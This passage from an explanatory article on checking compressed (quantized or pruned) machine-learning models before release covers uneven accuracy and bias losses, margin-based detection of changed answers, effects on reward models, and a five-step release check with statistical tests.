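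Wu and colleagues also measured how often the models preferred stereotyped answers. With one 3-bit method, this preference rose by about 6 percentage points for sentences about men and fell by about 4 for sentences about women, so the overall score barely changed. The shifts were much larger for some occupations. After half the weights of a Llama model were pruned, the preference fell by 53 points for "secretary", but the 95% interval runs from 14 to 78 points. The most extreme result among many occupations is also likely to be exaggerated by chance.

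The effect of compression can depend as much on an input's language as on its subject. *UniComp* reports that compressing Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits barely changed its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in English (61.38% to 61.36%), but lowered its score on a related test in 14 languages from 56.00% to 49.33%. An 8-bit version lost only 2.6 points on MMLU but 22 points on questions designed to detect social bias.

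None of these studies of uneven damage compared the affected inputs' neighbours before and after compression, so there is only indirect evidence that measuring neighbour overlap for each input would have identified those inputs.

### Inputs that were close to the borderline

Affected inputs can also be found using the margin, the gap between the model's two highest scores, and the evidence for this method is better. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted image networks to 8 bits with several standard tools. One converted version of ResNet-50 lost only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy on 7,854 images but gave a different answer on 4.07% of them. Of the changed answers, 114 went from right to wrong, 102 from wrong to right, and about a hundred from one wrong answer to another.

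For a typical image whose answer changed, the original network had given golden retriever a probability of 0.14 and cocker spaniel 0.12. Rane measured how well small margins like this in the original ResNet-50 predicted which answers would change, using AUROC, the probability that a changed image has a smaller margin than an unchanged one. AUROC was 0.90 to 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5. For two smaller networks that quantization had made much less accurate, it was lower, at 0.63 to 0.92, because many confident answers changed as well.

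Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found a similar pattern in reward models, which score the answers of other models. Compressing a one-billion-parameter reward model to 4 bits changed 119 of its 2,985 choices between two answers, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. Changes were most common on questions designed to mislead, where models of about this size changed 12% to 13% of their choices, compared with a few percent on easy conversations.

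The margin also works without a probe set. Zhou and colleagues trust the quantized model's answer only if its own margin exceeds a threshold set in advance on unlabelled inputs. They set the threshold so that at most 10% of all inputs would have a trusted answer that compression had changed. The rule accepted 85% of inputs to an image classifier, and only 1.5% of those had changed answers. For text search, it accepted just 11% of queries, because the best two documents usually have almost equal scores.

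An analyst could test whether overlap adds information beyond the margin by computing AUROC for each on the same inputs. The next step would be to check whether overlap still separates changed from unchanged answers among inputs with similar margins. If it doesn't, the margin is the simpler choice for classification. The analyst would still need overlap for embeddings that have no classifier yet.

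### A release check

These measurements answer different questions, so the order below starts with the ones that most directly concern users.

1. Task accuracy. Run both models on the same test items and count the answers that compression broke and fixed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact one-sided McNemar test, which gives the probability of at least this many broken answers if each changed answer were equally likely to be broken or fixed. For Rane's 114 broken and 102 fixed answers, it is about 23%, which is no evidence of a loss. A clear loss can justify rejecting the compressed model. The absence of one says little about small groups of users, or about tasks outside the test.

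2. Prediction disagreement. Count every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another, and compare the total with a rerun of the original, since numerical noise alone can change some answers, as Kübler and colleagues point out. It is worth including inputs with small margins in the original. Rane selected 200 of these before any conversion, and at least one changed in all 40 image-network conversions that altered 0.5% or more of decisions. Disagreement shows how many answers users will see change, but not whether they are worse. When Shewale and colleagues used quantized reward models to choose among 64 solutions to maths problems, the chosen solution changed for 15% to 66% of the problems, but the final answer for only 3% to 10%.

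3. Overlap against the harmless-change baseline. A clear drop below the baseline is a reason to investigate further, but doesn't by itself justify rejecting the model. A score equal to the baseline doesn't justify approving it either, because overlap misses some kinds of damage, such as errors in the output layer.

4. Review of the lowest-overlap inputs. Read them with their old and new neighbours, check label agreement where labels exist, and look for shared properties. This can suggest that the model has become worse at, say, Portuguese legal questions. It can't prove it, because the analyst has found the pattern by searching for one. It also can't reveal damage to kinds of input that the probe set doesn't contain.

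5. Targeted tests. Collect new items of each suspected kind and compare the two models' answers. Add any kinds that the application depends on, and those that other studies have found vulnerable, such as long calculations and languages other than English. If 300 independent items produce no failures, the failure rate for items of that kind is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This is the best basis for approving or refusing a particular use, but it doesn't extend to other uses.

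No single overlap score is a safe pass mark for every model, because the same loss can matter a lot in one application and very little in another. Zhou and colleagues gave the same quantized text vectors to a classifier and to a nearest-neighbour search. Quantization changed the classifier's answer for 8.6% of inputs and the top search result for 41.2%. A fixed bit width or sparsity is no safer as a standard, because its effect depends on the model. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same settings to twelve models and found that the damage differed by a factor of about 100. Model families also differed in whether mathematics, programming or question answering suffered most.

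A team can set its own limits instead, based on its harmless-change baseline and on how much a wrong answer would harm its users. It should write them down before seeing the results, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a model that is already smaller and cheaper to run.
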